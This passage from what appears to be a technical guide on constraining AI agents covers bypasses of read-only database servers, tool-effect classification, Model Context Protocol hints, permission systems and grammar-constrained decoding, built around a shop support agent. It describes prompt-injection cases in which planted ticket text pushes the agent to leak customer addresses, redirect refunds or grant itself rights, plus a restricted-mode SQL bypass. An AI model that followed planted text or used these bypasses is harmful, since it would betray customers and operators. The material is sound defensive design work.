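George Chen's report on GitHub explains that the server checked a function's name when the call was among the columns to return, but not when it was in the FROM clause, where a query normally names its tables. Chen tested both positions with a function that reads files on the database server. The server blocked the first call but returned the file's contents for the second. The read-only transaction still blocked writes, but it did not prevent the second call, which only read a file.

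VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates the fault's severity at 9.2 out of 10, although the fault allows no writes. Files on the server may contain passwords, so a "read" class that includes reading those files is too broad to allow as a whole. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) lists no fixed version. Chen proposed applying the function list to the FROM clause too, and running the server under a role that cannot read files.

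### Testing for these faults

A test has to look at the database through a separate connection, because the server's reply can be misleading. When Sawicki renamed the table through ProxySQL, the reply reported only that the SELECT had succeeded. (The next query failed with an error about commands being out of sync, which was another clue.)

| Fault | Test on a scratch database | Sign of the fault |
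|---|---|---|
| Check on the first word | Submit one statement with a permitted first word and a write in its body | The data change |
| Several statements | Submit a read and a harmless write together | The server answers the read instead of refusing everything |
| Gaps in a forbidden list | Go through every statement and function in the database's manual, with variations in quoting and comments | Something runs that nobody meant to permit |
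| Effects in function calls | Call a forbidden function in every position the grammar allows | The server refuses it in one position and runs it in another |
| Two parsers | Give both parsers the same strings, with unusual quotes and comments | They count different numbers of statements |

The tester has to watch for file reads, changed session settings and commands run on the server, because checking the tables alone would miss them. The tests also need to run with the product's default settings. pgAdmin's second attempted fix would have passed on a connection where somebody had filled in the blank setting.

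### Five design rules

Most of these failures came from servers that never properly classified statements by their grammar, so they aren't evidence against that approach. The servers checked for a word or a list of strings, or they parsed something different from what the database executed. Postgres MCP Pro comes closest to a fair test. Its parsing was sound, but the rules it applied to the parsed statements were incomplete. Five rules follow for anyone building a command language.

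1. Parse the whole input. The check should visit every part of the parse tree and refuse any part for which it has no rule. Searching the text for words is no substitute, since the same word may be a command, a column name or part of a customer's message.
2. Accept one statement per submission, and refuse the whole submission if there are more. Where the database can enforce this itself, as PostgreSQL does for prepared statements, the server should use that as well as its own count.
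3. List what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Both kinds of list will have omissions. An omission from a list of permitted functions makes a legitimate query fail, and somebody will complain. One from a list of forbidden functions may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.
4. Execute exactly what was parsed. The safest way is to use the parser of the system that will run the statement. Failing that, the server can discard the agent's text and write a new statement from the parse tree, quoting every value by the database's own rules. Nothing should be added after the check, as the database name was in Apache Doris's server.
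5. Run under a database role that lacks the right to write. The role should also lack the rights to read server files and run operating system commands.

### Why AWS calls the role the strongest control

In both September bulletins on its PostgreSQL server, AWS recommends the last rule as "the strongest control" because the database then enforces the limit itself, whatever SQL reaches it. The first four rules depend on the server's developers anticipating what a write might look like. The database refuses any statement that needs a privilege the role lacks, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

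*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system with two agents that answer questions about crime in Chicago. One has no check on its queries, but it cannot modify the data because it connects through a read-only role.

The same control would have contained most of the damage described above. The deletion through Anthropic's server and the renaming through ProxySQL would have failed under a role with only the right to SELECT. The attacks that ran operating system commands or read server files needed a superuser or a role with special rights. pgAdmin's assistant is harder to restrict because it uses its user's connection rights, so an administrator who wants this protection has to connect under a role with fewer rights.

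AWS Labs' example role can SELECT from every table in a schema, and its transactions are read-only by default. That default helps guard against accidents, but a session can switch it off, though it cannot grant itself a privilege the role lacks. The role also doesn't limit functions that run with their owner's rights, so the administrator has to check which of those functions the role may execute.

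For the shop in ticket 812, a read-only role would allow too much reading and block the 38-euro refund, which requires a write. With SELECT on the whole `orders` table, the agent could still follow planted instructions and read every customer's address. For agents that must write, AWS advises granting only the INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE rights they need on specific tables. But an agent with the right to insert rows in the payment table could issue a refund of 380 euros as well as one of 38.

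## Sorting an agent's actions into statement classes

A call to `issue_refund` or `send_reply` doesn't show its effects, so the designer of an agent's command language has to find out what each tool does and assign it to a class by hand. Later checks rely on these classes, so if the designer classes an order-deletion tool as a read, the monitor will let the deletions through.

### The procedure

1. List every operation the agent can cause. The running harness is the best place to look, since it may supply tools of its own, such as a file editor or a web search, that the project's documentation leaves out.
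2. Write down the effects of each operation: what it reads and changes, who receives information through it, what it costs, and whether it alters the set of tools or privileges. Include anything that the tool's code sets off elsewhere. The tool's description is only a starting point. It is better to read the code, or to make a test call, compare the system before and after, and log every outgoing connection.
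3. Split any operation whose effects depend on an argument. A tool `manage_order(order, action)` reads when the action is `view` and writes when it is `cancel`, so it should become two operations.
4. Give each effect a class and an object, for example "write, payment records".
5. Give the operation the highest class among its effects, using a fixed order. The monitor must still require a privilege for every effect on the list.

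Some things agents do, such as sending an email or paying for something, don't fit well in any of the four basic classes. The table adds three classes for these and lists the classes from lowest to highest.

| Class | Effect | What a privilege names |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Brings data into the agent's prompt | A table, file or mailbox |
| Write | Changes stored data | A table, file or mailbox |
| Disclose | Sends information to somebody outside the system | A recipient |
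| Spend | Commits money | An account and an amount |
| Execute | Runs code whose effects nobody can list beforehand | The environment the code runs in |
| Schema | Changes which objects, fields or tools exist | The list of tools, or a data layout |
| Permission | Changes who may do what | The recorded privileges |

The order of the classes is a matter of judgement, and a hospital might well rank disclosing above spending. An operation's single class is useful mainly for broad rules, such as "this agent never issues permission statements". More detailed rules use the operation's list of effects.

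The five tools of ticket 812 come out like this:

| Tool | Effects | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `read_orders` | Brings items, prices and addresses into the prompt | Read |
| `send_reply` | Sends text to an outside address; saves a copy with the ticket | Disclose |
| `issue_refund` | Pays out money; changes payment records; emails the buyer automatically | Spend |
| `add_tool` | Makes a new tool available, with whatever effects it has | Schema |
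| `grant_right` | Adds a privilege | Permission |

The automatic email is easy to overlook, and it can break one of the shop's rules. The agent may write only to the ticket's author, but `issue_refund` emails whoever placed the order. If customer 204 asks for a refund on somebody else's order, the email goes to that other person. Listing the email as an effect of `issue_refund` lets the shop see that the monitor needs to check who owns the order.

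If an outside company runs the model, every read also sends data to that company. The shop should decide once, when it chooses a provider, whether that is acceptable. Otherwise every read would count as a disclosure, and the distinction between reads and disclosures would be useless.

### Markers that already exist

Web services and tool servers already mark some requests as reads or writes, so a designer may hope to use those markers instead of examining each tool.

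Every HTTP request, the kind a browser sends to a website, names a method. GET asks for a resource, and POST submits data for processing. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) explains that when a method is "safe", as GET is, the client neither asks for nor expects any change to the state of the target. This describes the client's intention and doesn't restrict what the server does. A website that confirms an order when somebody visits a link breaks the convention, but the request still goes through as a GET.

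POST causes the opposite error. Many services use it for searches because a long query may not fit in a web address, and a monitor that allowed only GET would block those searches. Reschke and colleagues point out that an observer can't recognise such a search without specific knowledge of the server. Their specification adds a method called QUERY, which carries the query in the request body like POST but is safe like GET, though it helps only with services that adopt it.

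Even when a method clearly changes something, it doesn't show how much. PUT replaces a resource, but according to the web-caching project Varnish's copy of the main HTTP standard, it can also have side effects on other resources, and the exact effect can be known only at the server.

HTTP methods are still useful for matching requests that somebody has already classified. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves its research in a note-taking program. The user allows only POST requests to one address, `/api/v1/memos`, so the agent can create notes but can't read or disturb existing ones. The user knows from the service's documentation that this request creates a note, since the word POST doesn't show it. The user stores the rule in a read-only file. An agent with command-line access under the same user account could make the file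 writable again, so editing that file belongs in the permission class. Imbue presents the system as protection against accidents, and recommends adding a gateway and an isolated environment to protect against malicious agents.

GraphQL, a query language for web services, marks an operation's class in the text of the request. An operation begins with `query` for a read, `mutation` for a write or `subscription` for a continuing feed, and one without a keyword counts as a query. The language forbids side effects in queries but doesn't enforce this. The service's developers write the code that produces each field of the answer, and that code can perform a write during a query. A GraphQL document may also contain several operations, with a separate parameter selecting which one runs. A checker that looks only at the first keyword can therefore approve a query while the server executes a mutation.

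The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four hints to each tool. The Model Context Protocol schema reference gives these meanings and defaults:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates as well as additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
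| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. If a server gives no hints, the client should assume that the tool may destroy data and reach the outside world.

Accurate hints can still fail to separate harmless tools from dangerous ones. `grant_right` only adds a right, so it is neither read-only nor destructive. Granting the same right twice has no further effect, and the tool contacts nobody outside. A tool that labels support tickets would have the same four values. A tool that fetches web pages could fairly count as read-only, so a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run it without asking, even when the web address contains a customer's details.

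In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers published an account of the hints' limits. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still have it delete the user's files, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers add that hints don't help a model resist prompt injection, and that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data should use network controls or an isolated environment.

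They also point out that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. Searching a mailbox is much more dangerous when the agent can also send messages out. Many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Each tool's hints are fixed, so they can't describe a tool whose effects depend on its arguments. The charter of the Model Context Protocol group on tool annotations lists hints that change between calls as an open question. The hints are still useful as a first draft of the effect list, particularly for servers that the designer's own organisation runs.

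### Operations that look like reads or writes

Fetching a URL belongs in the disclose class because the request can send data out, and the privilege should specify the host that receives the request. If planted text leads the shop's agent to fetch `https://stats.example/?c=12+Mill+Lane`, the agent reads a page, but the owner of `stats.example` receives a customer's street address. Other systems along the way may also keep a copy, because URLs are more likely to be logged than request bodies.

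A fetch can stay in the read class if the agent cannot put data into the URL, for instance because it picks from a fixed list of pages on trusted sites. The sites must be trusted because an attacker who controlled one with 1,024 listed pages could learn ten bits from the agent's choice of page in each fetch, and a series of fetches could spell out an address.

In many mail systems, opening an email is a write because it marks the message as read. This can do harm in a shared inbox, where colleagues look for unread messages to see what still needs an answer. The best solution is to put fetching the message in the read class and make setting the mark a separate write. IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mailboxes, already allows this through PEEK, a form of its fetch command that leaves the mark unchanged. If the mail service offers only the combined operation, that operation is a write,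 with a privilege that covers only the mark. The mail program may also load remote images or send a read receipt, both of which tell the sender that somebody has opened the message. These are disclosures, and it is simplest to switch them off.

**Sending an email** belongs in the disclose class because its important effect is on the recipient, and the agent can't undo it. A two-class scheme would treat it as a write, since the only change in the mail system's own records is a new message in the "sent" folder. Saving a draft is a write, so the agent can write a reply and leave a person to send it.

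**Running code.** The designer can list the effects of a stored program that somebody has examined and classify it like any other tool. Arbitrary code that the agent writes, including shell commands, belongs in the execute class, because the statement that runs it doesn't show what it will do. It is safest to assume that the code will do everything its environment permits. A script in an environment with no network connection and one temporary folder can damage only that folder. With a network connection and the shop's passwords, the same execute statement could have any effect in the table, including granting rights.

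Some cloud databases charge for the amount of data a query scans, so a badly written SELECT can be expensive even though it changes no rows. Its highest effect is therefore spending rather than reading. Before the query runs, the monitor needs an upper limit on the price, either from an estimate or from a cap that the database enforces. Without one, it can't determine whether the query is within the agent's budget.

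### AC4A: actions defined by each application

A fixed set of classes won't suit every application. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a permission system for agents in which each application defines its own actions. A typical set is read, write and create. Because create is separate from write, a user can let an agent add calendar entries without letting it change or delete existing ones.

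A permission pairs an action with a set of resources, and the resources form a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. `Year(2026)::Month(June)` means everything in June 2026, so permission to read it covers each day of that month. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means every January.

For each call, a permission function takes the operation's name and arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts what the user has granted, one permission at a time, and allows the call only if nothing remains. SQL compares required and held privileges in the same way, but AC4A uses a tree of resources in place of tables and columns.

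In the main case study, an agent books a flight using a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent had permission to read June 2026, so it could look up free days that month, but AC4A blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but could book one only after the user granted the create permission for that flight. It then needed permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for an agent that used a browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page with dark boxes. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, so the study shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would stop a real agent's mistakes or obstruct its legitimate work.

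AC4A cannot check the permission function, and Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings its most significant practical limitation. Their example mapping for a calendar searches the operation's name for six words, such as "create" and "update", and treats any operation without one as a read. "Delete" is not among the six, so the mapping would class an operation named `delete_event` as a read. The database servers that searched for forbidden words had the same weakness, and a list of permitted operations would avoid it here too.

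Limits on amounts are also awkward to express in AC4A. To allow purchases under 200 dollars, an application has to define "checkout under 200 dollars" as a separate resource, and the shop would have to do the same for refunds of up to 50 euros.

### SecureGARD: what an action requires and changes

A class shows what kind of effect an action has, but not what must be true before the action is appropriate. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, describe actions by four relations to facts about the current task. The shop could describe its refund tool like this:

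| Relation | Meaning | Facts for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| requires | The fact must hold before the action | The order belongs to the ticket's author; no refund yet on this ticket |
| establishes | Success makes the fact true | A refund exists on this ticket |
| invalidates | Success makes the fact false | No refund yet on this ticket |
| observes | The result can confirm the fact | None |

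`read_orders` would observe who owns the order. Before each action *x*, SecureGARD computes the missing facts:

> *M* = Req(*x*) \ State

Req(*x*) is the set of facts that action *x* requires, and State is the set of facts the system has verified so far. An action is forbidden if it goes beyond what the user's request authorises. Otherwise it is ready when State contains every fact in Req(*x*), and waiting when it doesn't. A waiting action doesn't run, but the agent may take other permitted steps to establish the missing facts. The first refund on ticket 812 invalidates a fact that a second refund would require, so the second never becomes ready.

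Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. A planted email gives the attacker's address and says that somebody has already verified it. Sending requires a verified recipient, and text in an email can't verify one, so the action waits. The agent then finds a different address for Dora in the contacts, and SecureGARD forbids the original call. A simple disclose class would have shown only that the agent was about to send something.

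In tests on three benchmarks with two models, no prompt injection attack succeeded against SecureGARD. Without a defence, attacks on the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in 27.3% to 50.0% of cases. But the four relations seem to contribute little to that improvement. Of 477 attacked runs on one benchmark, another part of the system altered what the agent read in 421, and the check on proposed actions rejected or delayed an attacker's action in 13. When Xiong and colleagues removed the reasoning about facts, the attack success rate rose only to 0.21%. It rose further, to 1.7%, when they removed a simpler rule that forbids state-changing actions with no basis in the user's request. Applying that rule only requires distinguishing reads from all other actions.

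The protection also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed on the benchmark AgentDyn, from 73.3% to 26.7% with the stronger model, Qwen3.8-Flash. Attacks there had succeeded only 2.2% of the time even without any defence. For most designs, it therefore makes sense to start with classes and add required facts for the few operations where a mistake would be serious, such as refunds and outgoing messages.

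### Schema statements and closure

For an agent, the clearest example of a schema statement is registering a tool. Connecting a server is a larger change, because it adds all of the server's tools at once and puts descriptions written by somebody else into the agent's prompt. Changing the layout of the agent's memory also counts. If the agent keeps notes about customers between sessions, adding a note is a write, but adding a `refund_limit` field is a schema statement, since other software may come to rely on it.

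A schema statement can also widen permissions granted earlier. In AC4A, a permission on a calendar day covers anything the application later places under that day, such as a record of working hours. Sharma and Grossman present this as a convenience, because old permissions keep working. But the user who granted access to appointments never decided whether the agent should see working hours.

The most serious problem arises when an outside server can add tools while the agent works. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers to change the tool list as a side effect of other requests on the connection, but it lets the list change over time. Suppose the shop's harness fetches a list of five tools, and the designer has classified them all. The server's operator then adds `export_customers`, and the next time the harness fetches the list, it passes six tools to the model. The agent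 can now issue a statement that no class covers, because the tool didn't exist when the designer wrote the rules. The language is not closed, since the server's operator can change what it contains.

Notices of changes don't solve this. In the July 2026 revision, a server sends them only to clients that have asked for them, according to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also requires a time limit on each tool list, which is only a hint about how long a client may reuse the list before fetching it again. The harness can learn of a new tool through either mechanism, but must classify the tool some other way.

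A permission statement can also add commands to the agent's language. Servers may show different tools to callers with different rights, so granting the agent a new right can make more tools appear. A designer who forbids schema statements but allows some grants may therefore still have an open language.

To close the command language, the monitor needs its own list of approved operations and has to refuse everything else, whatever the server offers. For each tool, the list should hold a copy of the approved name, description and argument schema, so that the monitor can detect any change and block the tool until somebody has reviewed it. The monitor also has to identify each server by the connection the administrator configured, because tool names are unique only within one server and the protocol doesn't guarantee that server names are unique. If the monitor looked up classes by tool name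 alone, a newly connected server could offer its own `read_orders` tool and have it classed as a read.

This does not cover the code behind an approved tool. The operator of an outside server can change what `read_orders` does without changing its definition, and the monitor would receive the same statement as before. The shop can prevent this by running its own copy of the server, fixed at one version. If it has to use somebody else's server, it can limit the damage by giving that server credentials for only the data the tool needs.

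## Writing a closed grammar and holding the model to it

The shop now has a class and a list of effects for each of its five tools. It can use these to write the language in which the agent will submit requests.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines a grammar as *G* = (*V*, Σ, *R*, *S*). *V* contains the names for the parts of statements, such as `order`, and Σ contains the symbols that can appear in a finished statement. *R* contains the rules, or productions, and *S* is the name from which every statement starts.

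Here is a grammar for the shop, with one production for each class of statement it needs. As before, the arrow means "may consist of" and the bar means "or". Text in quotation marks appears exactly as written.

```
agent_statement → read | disclose | spend
admin_statement → schema | permission

read        → "READ ORDERS OF AUTHOR"
disclose    → "REPLY TO AUTHOR WITH" message
spend       → "REFUND" amount "ON" order
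schema      → "ADD TOOL" tool
permission  → "GRANT" right "TO" agent

message     → "REFUND_SENT" | "PHOTO_NEEDED" | "REFUSED"
amount      → nonzero | nonzero digit
order       → "#" digit digit digit digit
tool        → "track_parcel" | "cancel_order"
right       → "read_orders" | "send_reply" | "issue_refund"
agent       → "support_agent" | "stock_agent"
nonzero     → "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
digit       → "0" | "1" | ... | "9"
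```

Single spaces separate the words of a statement, and the characters of a number or order have no spaces between them. The write and execute classes have no production because none of the five tools belongs to them. The agent's parser starts from `agent_statement`, so the agent's language contains no schema or permission statements. The administrators' parser starts from `admin_statement`.

The harness turns each accepted statement into a tool call. On ticket 812, `READ ORDERS OF AUTHOR` becomes `read_orders(204)`.

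The shop could write the same language in JSON, the format most models use for tool calls, but the grammar would have to specify more than the JSON structure. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) prints a tool-call grammar in full. The grammar requires a name and a set of arguments, but the name can be any string, and an argument can be any string, number, list or object. Such a grammar accepts calls to both `grant_right` and `read_orders`, so any limits have to come from outside the grammar.

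### The choices behind the rules

Each argument has a type, which is the set of values it may take. An order is a number sign followed by four digits. An amount is a whole number of euros from 1 to 99, though a real shop would also need cents. If the model swaps the two numbers and writes `REFUND 5519 ON #38`, the parser rejects the command because the number sign is in the wrong place. Neither argument can hold a sentence copied from the ticket.

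*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) uses types more strictly, for plans in a simulated household. Its language has 36 kinds of action. Most take one object, three take two, and standing up takes none. The system offers an action only if the scene contains a suitable object for each argument.

**References to stored values.** The word `AUTHOR` is a reference that the harness replaces with the customer number or email address in the shop's own record of the ticket, so the model never writes either one. The agent can't follow the planted instruction in ticket 812 to send another customer's orders to an outside address, because the language has no way to name another customer or another address.

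*ToolFence* (2026) does something similar for tools such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and produces a plan that limits the agent's later tool calls. The plan sets the exact value of each sensitive argument, and each value can be used only once. The shop doesn't need a model for this step because its ticket system already records who wrote the ticket.

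The order number can't be a fixed reference, because a customer may have several orders and the agent has to choose between them. The agent therefore copies the number from the result of its earlier read, and something other than the grammar has to check who owns the order.

**Each submission can contain only one statement**, which is one of the design rules from the failed database servers. The grammar has no statement separator, so two refunds in one submission don't parse. A statement also can't contain another statement, so each belongs to exactly one class. In SQL, by contrast, an insertion may contain a query.

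The grammar should have no production that runs a string as a command. A production such as `"RUN" text` would bring the execute class into the agent's language, and the other productions would no longer limit what the agent can do.

**The grammar has no unbounded loops.** Each statement leads to one tool call and then ends. If the shop wanted to refund everyone who bought a recalled kettle, the designer could add a statement that refunds each order on a stored recall list, because the length of the list limits the number of refunds and the monitor could work out the maximum cost beforehand. A loop that runs until some condition holds has no such limit.

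### Three statements through the parser

The normal refund on ticket 812 is `REFUND 38 ON #5519`. The parser starts from `agent_statement`, finds that only `spend` begins with "REFUND", and matches the rest piece by piece. The result is a parse tree, which shows the rules that produced each part:

```
agent_statement
└─ spend
   ├─ "REFUND"
   ├─ amount
   │  ├─ nonzero: 3
   │  └─ digit:   8
   ├─ "ON"
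   └─ order
      ├─ "#"
      └─ digits:  5 5 1 9
```

The monitor can now list the privileges the statement needs. It gets the class, amount and order number from the tree, and the rest from the designer's effect list for `issue_refund`.

| Part of the tree | Effect | Privilege required |
|---|---|---|
| `spend`, amount 38 | Pays out money | Spend 38 euros from the refund account |
| `spend`, order 5519 | Changes payment records | Write on the payment record of order 5519 |
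| `spend`, order 5519 | Emails the buyer automatically | Disclose to the buyer of order 5519 |

Whether the agent holds these privileges is a separate decision, which the monitor makes after parsing.

Now suppose planted text persuades the model to send the money to a bank account:

```
REFUND 38 ON DE89370400440532013000
```

The parser matches everything up to "ON", then needs a number sign, finds the letter D, and rejects the statement. The monitor doesn't need a rule about bank accounts, because a bank account number isn't an order. But `REFUND 38 ON #5520` parses even if order 5520 belongs to somebody else, because it has the right type and the grammar contains no information about who bought what.

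The third statement asks for more rights:

```
GRANT issue_refund TO support_agent
```

This is a valid statement in the administrators' language, but no rule that the agent's parser can reach begins with "GRANT", so the parser rejects it at the first word. Even if an administrator at the shop accidentally recorded a privilege that let the agent grant rights, the agent would have no statement with which to use it.

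### How many statements the agent can write

The agent's language contains 990,004 possible statements. One is a read, three are replies, and the other 990,000 are refunds, each combining one of 99 amounts with one of 10,000 order numbers.

Few of these statements are permitted on ticket 812. If customer 204 has placed three orders, the agent may refund any whole number of euros from 1 to 50 on each, which makes 150 permitted refunds and 154 permitted statements in all. The other 989,850 refunds are well formed but unauthorised.

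It is better for the shop to keep the grammar fixed and check ownership and amounts against current records than to generate a new grammar for every ticket. A grammar for one ticket could include only the three order numbers and amounts up to 50, so every statement in it would be permissible when the shop generated it. But if the customer cancelled an order a minute later, the grammar would be out of date. And if the agent tried to refund a stranger's order, the shop would record only a syntax error, and staff would want to know what the agent had tried to do.

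Three stock replies won't satisfy many customers, so the shop may want to let the agent write its own:

```
message → quote text quote
```

Suppose `text` may be up to 500 characters long and use any of the 94 printable keyboard characters other than the double quotation mark, which would end the quotation early. The number of possible replies then rises from three to about 3.7 × 10⁹⁸⁶.

The language is still closed in the formal sense, since fixed rules generate every statement. A reply still belongs to the disclose class and can go only to the ticket's author. But the shop could read all three stock replies before the agent went live, which is impossible with 10⁹⁸⁶ of them. The agent could now promise the customer 500 euros or repeat anything it had read, and the parser would treat those replies like any others, because the grammar controls who receives the text but not its meaning.

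Templates with typed gaps are a compromise between fixed messages and free text. "We have refunded [amount] euros on order [order]" is more useful than a fixed message, and staff can still approve it in a single review that covers every value the gaps may contain.

### Two restricted languages in use

Apache SkyWalking, an open-source project for monitoring software systems, has a database called BanyanDB with a query language called BYDBQL. The project's *BYDBQL Agent TUI* documents a terminal program in which a coding agent, either Codex or Claude Code, answers questions such as which payment pages were slowest in the last half hour.

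The model gets only five tools, for listing and describing the stored data and for planning, validating and running a query. The program checks this list when it starts the agent and stops if it finds an unexpected tool. To propose a query, the model submits a plan in strict JSON, which the program compiles into BYDBQL. The compiler rejects unknown fields, unknown columns, joins and out-of-range limits. It returns an error with the permitted values, and the model gets at most three attempts before it must reread the data's description. The program ignores any BYDBQL that the model writes in its chat text.

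The program runs only a single SELECT or SHOW TOP statement, and it validates the exact text again just before running it. No person has to approve the query. That is reasonable for a read-only tool, although up to 50 rows of the result may go back to the model.

*SQL-Shaped Intent*, from the business analytics software company ThoughtSpot, describes AgentQL, a restricted dialect that looks like SQL but never runs as written. The software parses the model's statement into a specification of the question, and a conventional program then writes the SQL that the database executes. That program chooses how to join the tables and adds the filters that limit each user to certain rows. The model can't leave those filters out because it doesn't write the final query.

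ThoughtSpot chose SQL's syntax because language models are trained on so much of it. It left out anything its compiler can't fully check, including `SELECT *`, which selects every column. ThoughtSpot describes the benefit as "a bad query is a compile error, not an incident". It gives no measurements in its article, and it concedes that a misunderstood question can still produce a wrong answer, though the answer will stay within the user's permissions.

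ThoughtSpot's earlier language was too small. It couldn't express some questions that the query engine could have answered, such as which customers had spent less this year than last, ranked by the size of the drop. Each time the company extended the language and retrained its model to use it, new features appeared that the language couldn't express. A designer who starts with a very small grammar can expect the same pressure to keep extending it.

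AgentQL answers analytical questions and the BanyanDB agent runs only reads, so neither language needs statements for spending money or writing to customers.

### Rejecting bad statements

The simplest way to hold a model to a grammar is to let it write any text, parse the result, and refuse to run anything that doesn't parse. This works with any model, including those available only through a company's web service. A rejected statement has no effect on the shop's systems, so the model can safely try again.

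The parser's error message helps the model with its next attempt. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that turns spoken-style instructions into robot commands. When a command fails the grammar check, the system sends the model its previous answer, the parser's error and the elements the command allows.

The weakness of this approach is that the model has to learn the grammar from the prompt. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tested how well models do this. Some tests replaced familiar keywords with meaningless ones, so the models had only the rules to rely on. Even the strongest models had trouble producing the right structure, and some output that parsed did not do what the task required. This supports ThoughtSpot's choice of familiar syntax. The shop's words, such as READ and REFUND, should also be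 easier for a model than invented codes.

### Masking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid statement. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. Constrained decoding is applied after the model assigns the probabilities and before the software picks a token.

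Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, set out the general algorithm. The software passes the text so far and the whole vocabulary to a checker. For each token, the checker tests whether adding it would leave a valid beginning of a statement. It returns a mask, a list with a 1 for each valid token and a 0 for each invalid one. The software sets the probability of the invalid tokens to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to one, and picks from those. In the notation of Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick:

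> *p*′(*xₜ* | *x*₍<ₜ₎, *G*) ∝ *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₍<ₜ₎) · **1**[*xₜ* valid under *G*]

Here *xₜ* is the next token, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far, and the last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the planted line in ticket 812 has swayed the model. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After the mask | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|
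| (nothing) | `GRANT` 0.60, `REFUND` 0.30, `READ` 0.10 | `REFUND` 0.75, `READ` 0.25 | `REFUND` |
| `REFUND` | `380` 0.80, `38` 0.20 | `38` 1.00 | `38` |
| `REFUND 38` | `ON` 0.97, `TO` 0.03 | `ON` 1.00 | `ON` |
| `REFUND 38 ON` | `DE89` 0.70, `#` 0.30 | `#` 1.00 | `#` |
| `REFUND 38 ON #` | `5519` 0.90, `5520` 0.10 | No change | `5519` |

The mask removes the attempt to grant a right, the three-digit amount and the bank account. It removes nothing in the last row, because both order numbers have the correct form.

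The finished statement is a valid refund of 38 euros, but without the mask the model would have written it only about 1.6% of the time. The mask turned the model's attempt to grant itself a right into a refund, and left no trace of that attempt in the shop's log. A parser that rejected the original statement would have left a record for staff to investigate.

Masking one token at a time also distorts the choice between valid statements. Assume that the model always finishes a statement correctly once it has written `READ`. Without masking, it then writes a valid read with probability 0.10 and a valid refund with probability 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.97 × 0.30, or about 0.017. Sampling only from the model's valid statements would therefore produce the read 85% of the time. Masking produces the refund 75% of the time, because the mask at the first step doesn't account for the fact that most of the refunds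 the model would otherwise write are invalid. Researchers have developed methods that come closer to the correct proportions, but computing those proportions exactly is impractical.

### What masking costs

Researchers disagree about how much constrained decoding harms a model's reasoning. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. Among the six open models, whose weights anybody can download, asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Asking for a format caused almost no loss in three of the newer closed models, and some of their scores improved. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, instead attributes the loss to the decoder.

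Letting the model reason in ordinary text before it writes the constrained part avoids much of the problem. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six models reasoned freely about a word puzzle and then answered in JSON. Constraining only the answer raised accuracy for all six, by 1.1 to 2.7 points. An agent can likewise think in free text and then write its statement under the mask.

A badly placed constraint can stop an agent from acting at all. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found this in a working business system that needed web searches and a final report in a fixed JSON layout. They ran each model five times under each of three conditions: with tools only, with the layout only, and with both. All six open models called a tool in every run with tools only, but in none of the runs with both. The one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept calling tools throughout.

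Models in the Qwen family start a tool call with a tag whose first character is an angle bracket. The mask for the JSON layout never allowed that character in the positions that Li, Zhang and Lv inspected, so those models couldn't begin a tool call. Telling the models they had to use a tool didn't help, and neither did further training, because the mask applies after the model has computed its probabilities. Some models then filled the report with invented findings, and one labelled its text "Simulated Web Search Results".

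Running the model twice, first with tools and no layout, then with the layout and no tools, restored tool use to 100%, but it required another model call and more text to process. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-pass method. The software lets the model write freely until it produces a tag that names a tool, applies that tool's grammar to the arguments, and then lets the model return to free text.

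### Losing the ability to decline

Sometimes the agent should take no action. For example, if a customer asks a shop's agent for legal advice, the agent should not issue a refund. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested whether constrained decoding makes models worse at declining to act.

The experiment used 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle, and the same 200 requests with the suitable tool missing from the list, where the correct answer was "None". Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean under three conditions: writing freely, writing freely until the end of the first line, and choosing only from the ten tool names and "None". With repeated runs, there were 36,000 requests in total.

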